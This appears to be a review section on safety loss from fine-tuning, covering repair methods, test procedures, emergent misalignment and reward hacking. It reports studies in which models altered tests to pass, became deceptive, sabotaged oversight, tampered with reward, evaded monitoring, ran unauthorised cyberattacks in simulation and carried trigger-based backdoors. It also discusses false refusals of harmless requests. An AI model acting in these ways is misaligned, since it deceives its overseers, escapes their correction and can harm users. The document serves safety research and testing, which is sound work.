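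The patch's strength, α, also has to be chosen carefully. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, which reduced its refusal rate on one test from 87% to 57.5%. Applying the patch at full strength reduced the refusal rate further, to 13.5%, and lowered the score on a four-option medical exam from 50.6% to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With α = 0.2, the refusal rate rose to 72% and the exam score was 50.0%. SafeMerge, which changes only selected layers, also reached a refusal rate of 72%, with an exam score of 53.1%.

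Two repairs from 2026 use the refusal direction instead. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, extract a direction v of length one from the original model and change selected weight matrices in the fine-tuned model:

W_new = W + λvvᵀW

If the layer used to output h, it now outputs h + λ(vᵀh)v. Here vᵀh is how far h extends along v, so λ = 0.2 makes that part 20% larger. The patch is a small adapter that a team can attach to any fine-tune of the same original model and remove later. Extracting the direction takes a minute or two once the prompts are ready.

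Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, add a gate, so that the patch mainly affects harmful requests. Their method, SPECTRA, has two steps:

1. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model, collect the outputs of a layer, and find the few directions that account for most of them. Let Π be the matrix that keeps only the part of an output lying along those directions.
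2. Change the weights to W + αrrᵀΠW, where r is the original model's refusal direction.

The layer's output becomes h + α(rᵀΠh)r. For example, let r = (1, 0) and α = 0.5, with a single harmful direction, (0.8, 0.6). An output of (4, 3) lies along the harmful direction, so Π leaves it unchanged, rᵀΠh is 4, and the patch adds 2 along r to give (6, 3). An output of (−3, 4) is at right angles to the harmful direction, so Π reduces it to zero and the patch adds nothing. Real outputs fall between these two cases. Both methods only amplify an existing signal, so they should do little for a model that no longer produces one.

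Chhabra and colleagues tested five public fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. A Gemma model for finance improved most, with attack success falling from 21% to zero on plain harmful requests and from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful financial ones. This model also lost the most in other respects. Its score on a reading test fell by five points, and its false refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points. The other four models showed almost no change in false refusals, whereas SafeMerge raised them by 15 points on average across the same five models.

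SPECTRA helped the Llama models less. None of the three complied with plain harmful requests even before the repair, so it could help only with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals) and requests in the model's own field. For the finance model, the rate of harmful financial answers fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%. The researchers also tuned the strength and the number of directions for each model, and another team would have to repeat that tuning.

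Han and Takahashi's results show why a team should know how its model has drifted before patching it. They compared eight Llama-3.2-1B models with the official instruction-trained version. On average, the eight scored 4.9 points lower on safety and 9.5 points lower on general ability. The patch raised safety by about 8.5 points and did little for general ability. They report that it recovered about 55% of the overall loss, but that figure counts safety gains beyond the original loss as compensation for lost general ability. The four Qwen models had lost no safety on average but scored 20 points worse on a measure of wrongly refusing harmless requests, and a patch that strengthens refusal is a poor remedy for that problem.

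### Hardening a model before customers' data arrives

A provider that trains models on other people's data can prepare the original model once, in advance, instead of repeating the preparation for every job.

Vaccine, from 2024, shifts the activations during safety training by a fixed amount in the direction that most increases the safety loss. The model has to learn to refuse despite the shift, which should make it less sensitive to similar shifts during later fine-tuning. Booster, from 2025, simulates a small step of harmful training and makes that step less effective. Its objective is roughly

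L_safe(θ) + λ[L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − εu)]

L_harm is the loss on harmful answers, u is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, ε is the size of the simulated step, and λ is the weight on the second term. If the simulated step would reduce the harmful loss from 5.0 to 4.2, the bracket is 0.8, which safety training is meant to shrink.

In the database comparison, Vaccine reduced attack success only from 15.4% to 14.6% and added about an hour of computing. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined Vaccine with Booster. The combination took about four times as much computing as ordinary safety training. After harmful fine-tuning, it had the lowest score on OpenAI's content filter, 0.315, but Booster alone had the highest refusal rate, 50%. The researchers ran each method once on ten test prompts, so 50% means five refusals. They present the trade-off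 between safer content and firmer refusals only as an observed pattern, and the evidence is too limited for choosing between the methods.

Antibody is better suited to a provider that runs the training itself, because it also acts during the customer's fine-tuning. In the preparation stage, it reduces much the same quantity as Booster, but recalculates λ at each step and sets it to zero when ordinary safety training is making enough progress. During fine-tuning, it uses what the prepared model has learned about harm to give suspicious examples less weight, so the provider can train on a mixed dataset without deciding which examples to reject. Nguyen and colleagues report less harm and competitive task performance across several datasets and models. However, their attacks mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones. Examples that look harmless but train the model not to refuse would probably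 keep their full weight.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that preparation alone may fail when later training uses many steps or a high learning rate. A provider can limit both, but not once it has released the weights.

### Defences outside their own phase

Li and colleagues ran five experiments that paired a defence with an attack from a different phase of a model's life. The defences mostly failed:

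- **Hardening before fine-tuning, against a later backdoor.** The researchers prepared three models with Vaccine and two other methods, then planted a backdoor in the layer that turns tokens into activations. The triggers worked at least 98% of the time in all nine combinations.
- **Pruning after fine-tuning, against a backdoor from fine-tuning.** Antidote, which deletes weights that seem important for harmful answers, reduced attack success from 84% to 44% in the instruction-trained Llama-3.2-3B. In the base version, attack success rose from 64% to 98%, and compliance without the trigger rose from 4% to 88%.
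- **Correcting an adapter, against the same kind of backdoor.** Safe LoRA moves an adapter's weights towards the change that safety training originally made. It reduced attack success in four of five models, but often only slightly, as from 80% to 70% in the instruction-trained Llama-3.2-3B.
- **Correcting an adapter, against a backdoor merged in from another adapter.** Safe LoRA reduced attack success by about four points at most and left it above 86%.
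- **A detector, against a backdoor from fine-tuning.** The detector caught at most 2% of the prompts that contained a trigger, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

All five attacks were backdoors, and the first changed how a model classified text, which has nothing to do with refusal. The models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters. So the experiments are good evidence that a team shouldn't rely on a defence against drift to protect against a backdoor, but much weaker evidence about whether defences against drift at different phases would work well together.

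### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what the team can still change. Whichever method it uses, the team should compare the fine-tuned model with the original on both harmful and harmless requests.

| What the team has | What it can afford | What the evidence favours | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run that has not started | A modest increase in training time | Gentle settings and a constraint on the opening tokens; SafeGrad if drift is severe | Few direct comparisons, mostly on small models |
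| A finished model it can train further | A few minutes | Single-example repair, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | May increase false refusals |
| A finished model and its original, but no means of training | Seconds or minutes, plus time for tuning | SPECTRA, or SafeMerge if a safety-trained reference is available | Recovery is often partial |
| Many fine-tunes of one original model | One extraction, then a test of each model | The detachable patch from Han and Takahashi | Does not restore general ability or cure excessive refusal |
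| A service that trains on customers' data | Extra safety training, and changes to the training code | Antibody, followed by a repair if tests find drift | Harmless-looking data may get through |
| A model that may contain a backdoor | Any budget | Returning to a trusted checkpoint | Methods for drift are unreliable here |

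## Testing a fine-tuned model for lost safeguards

Whatever precautions a team takes during training, it can only find out whether the safeguards survived by testing the finished model. Safety assessments usually cover only the starting model, on the assumption that its safeguards will last. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 100 models in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*.

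The 100 models included medical and legal fine-tunes already in wide use, as well as fine-tunes made under controlled conditions from open foundation models. Khan and colleagues compared them with the models they came from, using both general safety tests and tests written for particular fields. Although the training was benign, the changes in measured safety were large and varied from model to model. Often the same model improved on some tests and got worse on others.

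Because fine-tuning can improve a model's results on one safety test and worsen them on another, a team can't assume that its own model has become slightly less safe overall. It also can't substitute one test for another or rely on an average. Suppose a legal assistant now refuses 10 percentage points more of the requests in a general test, and 10 points fewer of the requests for help in hiding money from a court. Its average refusal rate across the two tests is unchanged, but it has become worse at handling the requests its users are most likely to make. Khan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models need their own assessment, under conditions similar to actual use.

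Medical models also show that the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of how safe a model will be after fine-tuning. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical fine-tunes with their starting models and reports no significant overall gain in safety. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their starting models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The result for MedGemma depended on the model's size.

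A team can't rely on its task scores to detect lost safeguards either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also tracked two useful skills that its models had acquired through training. After the models were fine-tuned on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, both skills declined far less than attack success rose.

### A test procedure

The test has to compare the fine-tuned model with its starting model under the same conditions:

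1. Before training, choose the tests and decide how large a loss would stop the release.
2. Run the tests on the starting model, with the same prompts, system prompt, settings and grader that the fine-tuned model will get. A published score probably comes from different ones.
3. Fine-tune the model, then repeat the run with at least two other random seeds. The seed determines the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples.
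4. Test the model from every run. Use at least two general collections of harmful requests, harmful requests from the field of use, and harmless requests that sound alarming. Cover every language the model will serve.
5. Check that the answers are coherent and that the model can still do ordinary tasks.
6. Ask people to read a sample of answers from both models without telling them which model wrote which.
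7. Test again after any repair, merge or compression, so that the results apply to the version users will get.

The checks in step 5 can be fairly simple. Besides using seven sets of harmful prompts, Seth and colleagues tested whether models followed instructions and measured their perplexity. They also tested most models on the subject they had been trained on, for example with medical exam questions.

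Repeated fine-tuning runs can be quick, at least for small models. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3.35 billion parameters on 1,800 examples in about 78 minutes on a laptop, so three runs with different seeds would take about four hours. A team working with a much larger model may manage only one run. It can still test that model several times with the same prompts, and it should be wary of small differences in the results.

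### Where an ordinary test misses the loss

Many teams test safeguards only in English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on harmless data in nine languages. In some settings, compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold. The outcome depended heavily on the languages used for both training and testing, and measures of general ability didn't track it. Non-English training often changed the models' internal activity less than English training did, but it tended to leave them either too compliant or too quick to refuse.

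Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, as a business might, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. Then they gave it 291 harmful requests in those languages and in Swahili, which wasn't in the training data. A guard model, which screens text for harm, graded the answers. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

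| Language | Harmful requests: answers flagged, before and change | Harmful requests: refusals, before and change | Harmless requests: answers flagged, before and change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9%, +0.9 | 71.1%, −5.3 | 1.6%, +3.7 |
| Korean | 5.2%, +12.7 | 59.8%, −10.3 | 5.6%, +5.5 |
| Chinese | 8.6%, +4.4 | 66.3%, −8.1 | 4.8%, +7.5 |
| Swahili | 6.2%, +0.3 | 50.9%, −9.3 | 10.4%, +2.5 |

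The 0.9-point rise in English could easily be due to chance, so a team that counted flagged answers only in English would have approved this model. Testing only the training languages isn't enough either. When the researchers left Korean out of the training data, the share of flagged Korean answers still reached about 18% with each of the three seeds. Refusals in Swahili fell about as much as in the languages the model had trained on.

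Customer messages are a natural choice of fine-tuning data. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* tested models fine-tuned on 5,000 real pairs of messages between a booking service's customers and support staff. One version of the data had no personal details, one included them, and one included them with the speakers' roles swapped. Fine-tuning cut the share of harmful requests that the models firmly refused from an average of 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst in the models trained on data with personal details. At least a tenth of their responses were harmful and also leaked personal details.

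Removing names and addresses before training is therefore worthwhile, but it won't preserve refusals by itself. A refusal test won't measure leaks, since a model can reveal a customer's address while answering a harmless question. To find leaks, the team can search the test answers for names, addresses and booking numbers that occur in the training data.

Guard models, which other systems depend on to block harmful text, can lose their safeguards too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples. The refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero in IBM's Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% in WildGuard.

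These figures come from only 20 harmful prompts, so WildGuard went from seven refusals to one. The researchers identified refusals by keyword, which is an odd way to judge a model whose job is to label text. Granite Guardian's answers were all off-topic or incoherent, so it could no longer do its job, but it didn't start complying with the requests. Whether this is dangerous depends on whether the surrounding software blocks a message or lets it through when the guard gives no clear verdict. A team adapting a guard would also be more likely to train it on labelled examples from its own field than on Alpaca. The experiment is a good reason to retest any guard after training, but weak evidence about how much a sensibly trained one would lose. A better test would use a few hundred labelled texts, both harmful and harmless, and count the misses and false alarms.

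A team that uses a guard model as its grader should keep the guard's weights fixed throughout the comparison, because otherwise it can't tell whether a change in scores came from the fine-tuned model or the grader.

### How much a score moves by chance

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 300 test prompts before fine-tuning and 4% afterwards. The rate has doubled, but this is a rise from six answers to twelve. To judge whether chance could explain it, divide the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one random set of prompts to another:

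z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of prompts given to each model. With 300 prompts, the standard error is 0.0139, so the rise of 0.02 is about 1.4 standard errors. If the two models were equally safe, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. With 1,500 prompts, the standard error is 0.0062 and the same rise is about 3.2 standard errors, so such a gap would appear by chance in about one in 800 tests.

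That formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. But both models answered the same prompts, so they can be compared with McNemar's test, which Nikkumbh and colleagues used and which counts only the prompts where the two models differ. Suppose the six prompts that drew harmful answers at first still do, and six others now do as well. If each of those six changes were equally likely to be for better or worse, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Now suppose that ten prompts got worse and four got better. The totals are again six and twelve, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The totals alone can't distinguish these cases, so a team should keep the result for every prompt.

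Both calculations account only for the choice of prompts, but training a model and generating its answers also involve chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Some further runs brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They then counted how many of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench each checkpoint fulfilled.

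The widest of many gaps between seeds was among Llama models trained on Dolly. With identical data and settings, they fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a gap of about 3.2 standard errors by the formula above. Someone who compared the two results, believing that one came from a safer method, would have reported a convincing improvement where none existed. Typical gaps are smaller. Fine-tuning also made these two models substantially more harmful with every seed, so the direction of the change was much more reliable than its size.

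The same model's score varied from one test to the next, usually more after fine-tuning than before. The cause is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero the model always takes the most likely token, while at 0.7, the other value the researchers tried, it sometimes takes a less likely one. One fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and wrote the racist text on another. The Llama models were on average more harmful at 0.7 than at zero, but temperature made no clear difference to the Mistral models. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing across all the settings that users can change. A team that tests only at zero to get consistent results may miss harmful responses that users could get at other temperatures.

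The number of training passes also matters, but studies conflict on its effect. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level as training continued. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same institution, found that safety generally got worse over the first two passes and then improved. A score from the second pass is therefore weak evidence about a checkpoint from the fifth, which is one more reason to test the checkpoint that users will get.

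### When the grader is wrong

A larger test reduces chance error but leaves the grader's mistakes in place. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, chose the most accurate checkpoint for each task, and gave it 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, labelled these shares of the answers harmful:

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
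|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science, with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Science, multiple choice | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Reading, true or false | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The Qwen models' very poor safety results after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science partly reflect a lost ability to hold a conversation. The training answers in that dataset were single letters, and the researchers found that models trained on it often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, though a single letter gives no harmful help.

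Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. They calculated it with GPT-2, a small, old language model, and found that Qwen 4B's harmfulness rate tended to rise with perplexity. Measuring perplexity is an easy way to catch gibberish, but it is less likely to catch a fluent answer to some other question, so someone still has to read a sample. If a model will only ever answer multiple-choice questions, the researchers suggest rewriting the safety test in that format. They cite evidence that harmful requests in a forced-choice format can get past refusals, so a model that responds to an open-ended test with harmless single letters might still do badly on a multiple-choice one.

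Different graders can also rate the same coherent answer differently. After training on Alpaca, the models gave more answers that counted as compliance than Llama Guard classified as harmful, because some answers engaged with a request without giving dangerous help. In Llama 1B the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth training passes, harmfulness fell while compliance generally rose. Fraser and colleagues found the same gap in individual answers. When asked for political insults to use on a relative, a Llama model produced a dull remark about the economy and a Mistral model produced a stream of abuse. The grader counted both as compliance, but a separate toxicity tool scored them 0.04 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

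The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After mathematics training, Llama 8B was much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a set of 500 prompts chosen for their plainly harmful intent. This result shows, in one model with one grader, the same pattern that Khan and colleagues found across their 100 models.

Nikkumbh and colleagues compared a guard's judgments with those of human readers. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read the Korean answers from one seed without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. On that run, the share of answers judged harmful rose by 14.1 points according to the guard and by 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points according to the readers, or roughly 40% to 75% of the guard's figure. The loss was real but smaller than the guard's results indicated. One of the researchers had also read two samples from this model and found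 no clear rise in either, with harmful answers going from 1 to 5 out of 94 and from 5 to 11 out of 145.

The readers disagreed more about a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1. The guard's rate for Korean answers rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, but two readers detected a rise and two did not, on samples of 50 to 150 prompts. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the rise likely but not established.

A team without native speakers can at least run the same guard on answers to harmless prompts. A rise in flagged answers to these prompts is unlikely to reflect a rise in harm, so it roughly measures how much a new style of answer affects the guard's results. In Korean, the share of flagged answers to harmless prompts rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning. Subtracting this from the 12.7-point rise on harmful prompts leaves 7.2 points, which is close to what the readers found. In Chinese, the rise was larger on harmless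 prompts than on harmful ones, so the guard's results don't show that harm increased.

The subtraction is crude because the harmless prompts were written to sound dangerous, a model that refuses less will answer more of them, and nobody read the answers to see whether some deserved a flag. Using a different guard wouldn't necessarily help. On 30 Korean answers that the researchers had labelled themselves, their chosen guard matched 24 of the labels, and three alternatives matched between 18 and 22.

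### When a drop should block release

A small test rarely finds a statistically clear rise, so the absence of one is a poor reason to release a model. It's better to estimate how large the rise could plausibly be. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the measured difference will usually contain the true difference. In the example of a rise from 2% to 4%, the range is −0.7 to 4.7 points with 300 prompts and 0.8 to 3.2 points with 1,500.

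Suppose the team decided beforehand that it could accept a rise of up to four points. The large test supports a release even though it found a clear rise, because its whole range is below four. The small test found no clear rise, but the true rise could be above four, so that result isn't enough to support a release. If the limit had been half a point, the large test would rule out a release. The right limit depends on what the harmful answers would help people do and what other protections are in place between the model and its users.

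If the fine-tuned model gives usable help with a serious attack that its starting model refused to give, the team should hold the release until it has fixed the problem, even if this happens only once in 1,500 prompts. Passing a general test is weak evidence against such failures. SORRY-Bench, for example, has only ten prompts for each of its 44 kinds of harm, so a model that would comply with a quarter of requests of one kind still has about a 6% chance of refusing all ten. A team worried about a particular kind of harm needs many more prompts about it.

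When tests disagree, the one closest to the intended use should count most, and a serious failure on it should block release even if the average has improved. A team that runs many comparisons will also see some false alarms. Five tests in four languages make 20 comparisons, and with the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant even if nothing had changed. The team should therefore repeat the failed test with new prompts. New prompts are also necessary when a team picks the safest of several runs, because that run's score is probably partly due to luck.

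If a model fails, developers can apply one of the repairs described earlier and rerun the whole test, including the harmless requests. Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed copies of the original model's refusals into the training data, which reduced the rate of flagged Korean answers to about 6% with two of the seeds. But the model then refused about 15% of harmless English requests, up from 9.6% before any fine-tuning.

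Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model safer. Qwen 4B's harmfulness rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after mathematics training, although it started unusually high and finished in the same range as the others. An improved safety score should get the same checks as a worse one, because a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense can also score well.

Fraser and colleagues found another improvement when they trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the same sort of data that had made the open models worse left it less harmful than the original. They suspect OpenAI had added protections during training or when the model answers, and the service's log mentioned a safety evaluation. A customer can't see such protections and may not know if the provider later changes them, so the test needs repeating from time to time. It would also be wise to tell the provider about the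 test beforehand. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten SORRY-Bench prompts about promoting political beliefs, and they had to finish the work without those prompts.

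## Checking for misbehaviour outside the trained task

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can cause broad misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Some of these models do reasonably well on refusal tests but give harmful answers to harmless questions on subjects unrelated to their training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice. Its answers to ordinary questions became harmful, but a standard test of harmful requests showed no strong change.

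### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

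How often it did so depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites the original rates of 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The original researchers had picked the eight because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the better guide to how widespread the problem was.

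Two control sets helped to narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so flawed code was not enough by itself. Betley and colleagues suggested that the unrequested flaws mattered because they implied malicious intent.

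A model trained to write insecure code only when a trigger was present also misbehaved on other subjects, but only with the trigger. An attacker could therefore plant a backdoor that makes a model hostile on many subjects using only examples of code.

Training on bad advice has a stronger effect than training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect set caused broad misalignment, and the matching correct sets did not. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests was affected about as much, so a loss of refusals can't fully explain the misalignment.

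### A bad character already in the model

The leading explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to continue text by all kinds of writers and fictional characters, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more likely, such as a habit of writing as a malicious or reckless character would. That habit affects answers on every subject.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features. They tested the effect of each of the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest influence on misbehaviour was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting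 it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other influential features concerned sarcasm.

The rise in the toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had selected features that rose in misaligned models. The steering experiments are better evidence. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models, where steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

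Nadaf identified the relevant directions before any fine-tuning had taken place. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The directions found in four unrelated fields overlapped heavily. Nadaf then removed them during fine-tuning on bad advice, or added them to the original model:

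| Version of the model | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with an equal number of random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, with the persona directions added strongly | 45.4% |

This is the most direct support for the persona explanation, but it has a serious weakness. Removing the persona directions during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on. The intervention may have kept the model from learning to be reckless about anything, leaving no narrow behaviour to generalise. Removing the directions only after training cut misalignment by about a third, so either other parts of the model also contributed or the later intervention was too weak. All of these results come from one model.

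### How general is the effect?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, testing them with 240 unfinished sentences. A model counted as emergently misaligned only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code did. GPT-4o met this standard. Among the open-weight models, the instruction-trained DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, met it with both random seeds. Three others met it with only one seed, and seven with neither.

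Nadaf's results with insecure code also fit poorly with the original account. The 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, but 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, which was supposed to be harmless.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results from training for too long. In the seven affected runs of open-weight models, the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared had learned 93% of the coding task on average. OpenAI's service did not give them intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

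However, they treated a checkpoint as safe if their test found no significant difference from the control, so they could have missed a small one. The result of two out of 12 also applies specifically to insecure code. When they trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while preserving at least 90% of task performance. The problem therefore looks much more general for bad advice, although the test sentences were also closer in subject to medical advice than to code.

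Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules for fine-tuning on risky financial advice. They found none that gave meaningfully better behaviour outside that task for the same training loss.

### A plainer account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that ordinary generalisation can explain the misbehaviour without a hidden character. On their account, a model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training prompts. Using activations from before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. They then fine-tuned the models and had another model rate how evil the answers were.

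Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and the evil rating was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 would mean that the rating always fell as distance grew. These figures use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer worked best, so predictions for individual prompts would be less accurate. Still, Zhang and colleagues found something similar using another method. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmless the later answers were.

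Three other results from Li and colleagues count against a single bad character:

- Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, although the content stayed the same.
- Removing a "misalignment direction" taken from a model trained on insecure code made a medically trained model worse. Its misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.
- Models that were simply told to act evil showed no consistent link between distance and misbehaviour, unlike the fine-tuned models.

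Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of their insecure-code model to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery, after 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the repaired model then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the model no longer resisted the second round, and they report that most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared. They tested one model on eight questions and did reproduce the original misalignment, so their result doesn't show that the misalignment isn't real. It is a good reason to match answer lengths in any test of a repair.

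### What each side would have to show

The distance account better explains where misbehaviour appears than whether it appears. Betley and colleagues' secure-code and insecure-code datasets contain the same requests, so any test question is equally far from both, yet only the insecure-code dataset causes the misbehaviour. Supporters of this account need a measure that also includes the answers and can identify dangerous datasets before training. Those who attribute the misbehaviour to overtraining need a stopping rule, chosen in advance, that works for bad advice as well as for code.

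Supporters of the persona account need to stop the misbehaviour from spreading, in several model families, while still letting the model learn the narrow task. They also need to explain why the format of the data matters so much. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models may learn "conditional personas" that appear only in certain contexts. If so, a bad persona could explain the kind of misbehaviour, and similarity to the training data could explain when it appears.

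### Reinforcement learning without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Few developers would do that on purpose. They are more likely to encourage reward hacking by accident. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes reward hacking as a strategy that scores highly but is not what the developer intended. For example, a coding model might alter the tests instead of fixing the program.

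In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the spread of misbehaviour beyond cheating.

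The OpenAI researchers found a narrower effect when they trained a model to cheat on coding problems. The model scored 0% on their test of broad misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A team that relied on the broad score would have missed both changes.

A model can also learn to do whatever its grader rewards. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards the right thing, because the model then behaves as its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished seeking reward from following the developers' wishes in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced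 a task they could complete only by breaking a promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. The trend was weaker on some other tasks. These checkpoints had also received no safety training, so the numbers do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They do show that ordinary capability training can produce this tendency without any bad examples.

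*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* describes a more extreme case. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its training environments where it knew cheating was possible. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in tests that had no clear grader. A team that has used reinforcement learning should therefore test the model on tasks with a visible score and an opportunity to cheat, as well as on open questions. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the misalignment was. It has since added tests, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

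### Remedies that hide the problem

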